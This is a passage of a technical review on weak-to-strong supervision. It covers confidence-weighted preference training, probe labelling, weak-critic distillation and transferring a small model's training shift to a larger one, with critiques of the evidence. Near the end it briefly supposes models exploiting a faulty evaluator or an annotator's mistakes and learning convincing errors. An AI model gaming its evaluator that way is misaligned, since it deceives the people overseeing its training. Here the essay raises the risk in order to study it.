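If weak annotators mostly err on close calls, training should rely less on those pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, multiply each pair's loss by the annotator's confidence,

$$C = 2\,\sigma(\Delta) - 1,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A gap of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.24, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91, so the clearer pair counts nearly four times as much. They report that a generator trained this way, with human labels for 20% of the data, beat one trained by ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it.

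That result comes from single runs. The researchers also measured success by how often a reward model preferred the trained generator's response to one from the fine-tuned starting model, but they fine-tuned each starting model on the responses that its own set of labels favored. If they compared each generator with its own starting model, the human-labeled generator may have been compared with a stronger model. The method also changes both who labels the pairs and how much each pair counts. Giving human labels the same weights would show which change helped.

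Galatolo and Beloucif used as few as 500 human labels to train a linear probe on a language model's internal activations, then used the probe to label up to 50,000 pairs. With Qwen3 0.6B, the probe agreed with the human labels in HH-RLHF 57.7% of the time, while the model did no better than chance (49.6%) when asked directly which response was better. The model's activations thus contained some information about preferences that its answers didn't reflect.

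They also trained another generator directly on the same 500 labels, a comparison missing from the earlier work. They report that the generator trained on the probe's labels was better, and often competitive with generators trained on 50 to 100 times as many human labels. However, the main judge was Qwen2.5 14B, whose verdicts on HH-RLHF may be unreliable. When the researchers had the newer Qwen3 14B label that dataset, it agreed with people only 47.2% of the time. Qwen2.5 14B is a similar model, so its preference for one generator is weak evidence that the annotators would prefer it.

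Judges may be even less suitable for groups whose preferences differ from those that developers usually train for. Galatolo and Beloucif studied PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. They found that preferred and rejected responses formed separate clusters in a pretrained model's activations, but the separation shrank or vanished after standard preference training. Labels from such groups would be hard to replace with a judge's.

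### Criticism in place of grades

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea that criticizing a hard answer can be easier than grading it. Grading may require the supervisor to solve the problem, but useful criticism may only require noticing that the answer ignores a condition or skips a special case. The stronger model can then work out the correction.

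The researchers first tested a weaker model's feedback without any training. The strong model answered, the weaker one wrote a critique, and the strong model revised its answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions, IFEval tests whether a response follows precise instructions, and the AIME row combines the 2024 and 2025 competitions.

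| Test | Strong model and critic | One attempt, alone | One attempt, revised | Any of 16 attempts, alone | Any of 16 attempts, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | Phi-4 14B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

Only the gain on IFEval is clearly large. On a single attempt, the gain on GPQA Diamond is about three questions out of 198, and the gain on AIME is two problems out of 60. The 16-attempt figure for GPQA is misleading because the questions are multiple choice. Random guessing among four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts, so a critique can raise this score just by making the model change its answer.

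On IFEval, much of the gain may come from having a second try. Jin and colleagues picked out critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and used them to revise all 16 answers to the same problem. The score still rose from 77.8% to 88.0%, nearly four-fifths of the gain from ordinary critiques. A run in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique would measure the critic's contribution. But on GPQA Diamond, the harmful critiques left the 16-attempt score slightly below that of the strong model working alone, so the critique's content did matter there.

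To make the improvement permanent, the researchers train the strong model to behave as if it had already read a good critique:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each problem, and the weak model criticizes each answer.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the critique.
3. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique passes a rubric for relevance and usefulness.
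4. For each critique that survives, two versions of the strong model process the original answer token by token. The teacher version sees the critique $f$, and the student version doesn't. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's by minimizing

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$ and the teacher's predictions stay fixed during the update. The updated model then writes new answers, which get new critiques.

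On IFEval, this raised Phi-4's average score from 61.6% to 68.7%, and most of the gain lasted until the end of training. The science result is much weaker. Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 38.2% to 42.7% on 121 held-out GPQA questions after six passes through the data, but fell to 39.3% after four more. Reporting the checkpoint that scored best on the test questions overstates the gain a developer could expect.

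The filter also undermines the main reason for using a weak critic. Jin and colleagues present the method as suited to tasks that the supervisor can't judge, yet the third step requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct. Anyone with that information could train the strong model by ordinary reinforcement learning, so the method should beat a run that uses the same answers directly. The method may still be valuable if criticism helps the model learn more from each known answer, because it gives feedback on every token and not just on the final result.

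### Using the change that training made

A small model that has already gone through preference training or reinforcement learning carries a record of that training in its probabilities. Taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal odds and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Someone with copies of the small model from before and after training can therefore recover a reward without the original reward model. The log-ratio is also a sum over tokens, so it gives a larger model a dense reward, with a separate score for each token rather than a single score for the whole answer.

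For example, suppose a solution has reached a point where the next token is either "Check" or "So".

| | "Check" | "So" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Small model after training | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Log-ratio | +0.69 | −0.29 |
| Large model at the start | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Large model after copying the small one | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Large model after applying the shift | 0.80 | 0.20 |

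Training made the small model check its work more often, but still less often than the large model already did, so copying the small model would make the large model worse. The large model can instead apply the change that training made to the small model, which multiplied the probability of "Check" by 2 and that of the alternative by 0.75. Multiplying the large model's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 by these ratios gives 1.2 and 0.3, or 0.80 and 0.20 after rescaling. A coefficient $\alpha$ controls how close the large model stays to its starting point by raising the ratios to the power $1/\alpha$. The probability of "Check" would rise to only 0.71 with $\alpha = 2$, and to 0.91 with $\alpha = 0.5$.

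Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to a fixed set of responses. Their loss makes the large model's log-ratio match the small model's, up to a factor $\gamma$ that plays the role of $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log\frac{\pi^{\text{large}}_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

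Qwen2 models with 1.5 billion parameters were trained by DPO on UltraFeedback, and the resulting shift was transferred to models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts where a language model judges the responses.

| 7B generator | Before | DPO on UltraFeedback | Shift from the 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the base model | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
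| Official instruction-tuned version | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |

The small instruction-tuned model had improved only from 2.4 to 4.0, and Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the larger model gained so much more. One possible reason is the choice of $\gamma$. They set it to 0.1 in their dialogue experiment, which multiplies the small model's log-ratio by ten. DPO may also be a weak baseline, since it didn't improve the instruction-tuned model at all and the researchers found it hard to tune in the dialogue experiment. A shift from an even smaller model, with half a billion parameters, still raised the instruction-tuned generator to 45.0, although DPO had not improved that small model. This suggests that some of the gain comes from a general change in style that the judge rates highly.

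The method saved no preference labels in this comparison, because the small model learned from the same UltraFeedback preferences as the DPO generator. Those preferences came from GPT-4, a stronger model.

### Transferring reinforcement learning from 1.5B to 7B

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scores the large model's own answers with the small model's log-ratios. At each position, training raises or lowers the probabilities of the large model's 16 most likely tokens according to those log-ratios, with a KL penalty.

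The small model in the main experiment was JustRL-1.5B, which reinforcement learning had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on AIME 2024. Training the larger R1-Distill-7B to copy it lowered the larger model's score from 56.7% to about 50%, because the small model's final probabilities reflect its limited ability as well as what it learned. Transferring only the change that reinforcement learning had made to the small model's probabilities improved all three of the larger models tested.

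| Generator | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |

Feng and colleagues compared this method with running reinforcement learning on the large model directly. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B with GRPO, saved it every 300 steps, and transferred the shift from each saved version to R1-Distill-7B. They also trained R1-Distill-7B itself with GRPO. Transfers from step 600 onward beat direct training on AIME 2025 at comparable elapsed time. On 32 A100 processors, a full run of 1,500 steps took about 160 hours for the small model and 320 hours for the large one. A transfer took four hours on eight processors. In total, the indirect route used about 5,150 processor-hours, roughly half the 10,240 used by direct training.

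The paper's headline result is a ten-point gain for Qwen3-1.7B in four hours, but that time doesn't include training the small model. Leaving it out is fair if the small model already exists or if developers reuse its shift for many larger models, but not if they are starting from nothing.

Transferring the shift from the small model to a larger one saves rollouts, the answers that a model must generate during reinforcement learning. It doesn't save labels here, because the small model learned from mathematics problems with known answers, and direct training of the larger model could have used the same problems. The transfer would save labels only if training the small model took fewer of them than training the larger model directly.

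The recovered reward is also less reliable than the formula suggests. The formula assumes the small model reached the optimum for a reward with a KL penalty, but in the comparison with direct training, Feng and colleagues set the penalty to zero. The log-ratio then shows which tokens training made more likely, for whatever reason. If the small model had learned to exploit a faulty evaluator, the log-ratio would reward the same behavior in the large model.

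Like other learned rewards, this one can mislead a generator whose outputs differ from those the reward was learned from. A higher average reward didn't reliably mean higher accuracy. Training the large model on answers of up to 6,000 tokens moved it further in the direction of the shift than a limit of 2,000 did, but its accuracy was lower (45.6% against 48.8%), perhaps because the small models gave poor feedback on the later parts of long solutions. The best length and the best KL coefficient varied between pairs of models, and finding them requires problems with known answers.

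### The human work that remains

A weaker model can extend human judgment to more data, but all of these methods need some initial judgment that the model can't supply. The weak annotators were trained on between 500 and 50,000 human preferences, the causal event extractor's evaluator still needed about half of its original labels, and the evaluator used on hard mathematics problems needed labels for easy ones.

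Filtering critiques requires a known answer for every training problem, and so does the reinforcement learning that produces a transferred shift. This requirement is easy to overlook because many datasets include the answers. Existing mathematics datasets provide them at almost no cost, but in a field such as law or medicine, a specialist would have to write each one, which would cost far more than choosing between two responses.

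Testing can require more labels than training. To estimate a win rate near 50% to within $m$ with 95% confidence, a developer needs about $(0.98/m)^2$ independent comparisons. A margin of five percentage points requires 384 comparisons, and a margin of three requires 1,067, more than twice the 500 labels that trained the linear probe. Using a reward model as the judge avoids the expense of collecting these labels, but its judgments may share the training labels' errors.

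Finally, people have to keep checking the weak annotator as the generator changes. In most of the labeling experiments in this section, the annotator labeled a fixed set of pairs once, so the generator had no chance to find and exploit the annotator's mistakes. Afzali and colleagues suggest reusing a trained annotator on new responses, which would save more labels, but those responses would differ more from the annotator's training data. Checking the annotator at five stages of the generator's training, with 400 human comparisons at each, would take 2,000 labels. People with enough time and expertise to avoid being misled should do some of these checks, since training on hurried approval can teach a generator to produce convincing mistakes.

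### A fair comparison at equal cost

Text classification allows a simpler comparison of human and machine labels than generator training does. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares classifiers that detect hate speech on TikTok, trained on 3,800 labels from either people or language models. Classifiers trained on the better language model's labels did as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. With 24,774 machine labels, which together cost about a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels, the machine-labeled classifier outperformed the human-labeled one on three of four underlying models.

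In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), by contrast, classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels beat those trained on the same number of machine labels by 2.9 to 3.3 points of F1. Using 7.6 times as many machine labels cost almost nothing extra and narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Whether quantity can make up for quality evidently depends on the task. Training a generator also poses a problem that classifiers don't face, because the generator changes in response to its evaluator.

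For generators, researchers should fix a total budget for human work, measured in money or hours, and count every label used for training, tuning and stopping. They could then spend the same budget in several ways:

- train the generator directly on human preferences;
- train a small annotator on those preferences and have it label a large pool of new pairs;
- do the same with an annotator as large as the generator;
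- buy reference answers and use them either to filter a weak critic's comments or as direct rewards;
- spend half of the budget at the start and the rest on labeling the generator's own outputs during training.

Researchers should start all the generators from the same model and, as a control, train one more copy on the same responses with coin-flip labels. They should repeat each run with several random seeds and at several budgets, such as 500, 5,000 and 50,000 preference labels or their equivalent in cost. People who did not label the training data should then compare the outputs without knowing which method produced them. The budget should exclude the cost of this final test, which would be the same for every method.

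If the small annotator beats direct training at 500 labels but not at 50,000, it is useful mainly when labels are scarce. If it wins at every budget but the coin-flip copy does nearly as well, the gain comes mostly from the extra responses rather than the weak labels. If spending half of the budget during training beats spending all of it at the start, developers should use weaker models to free people to check new outputs, not to replace them.
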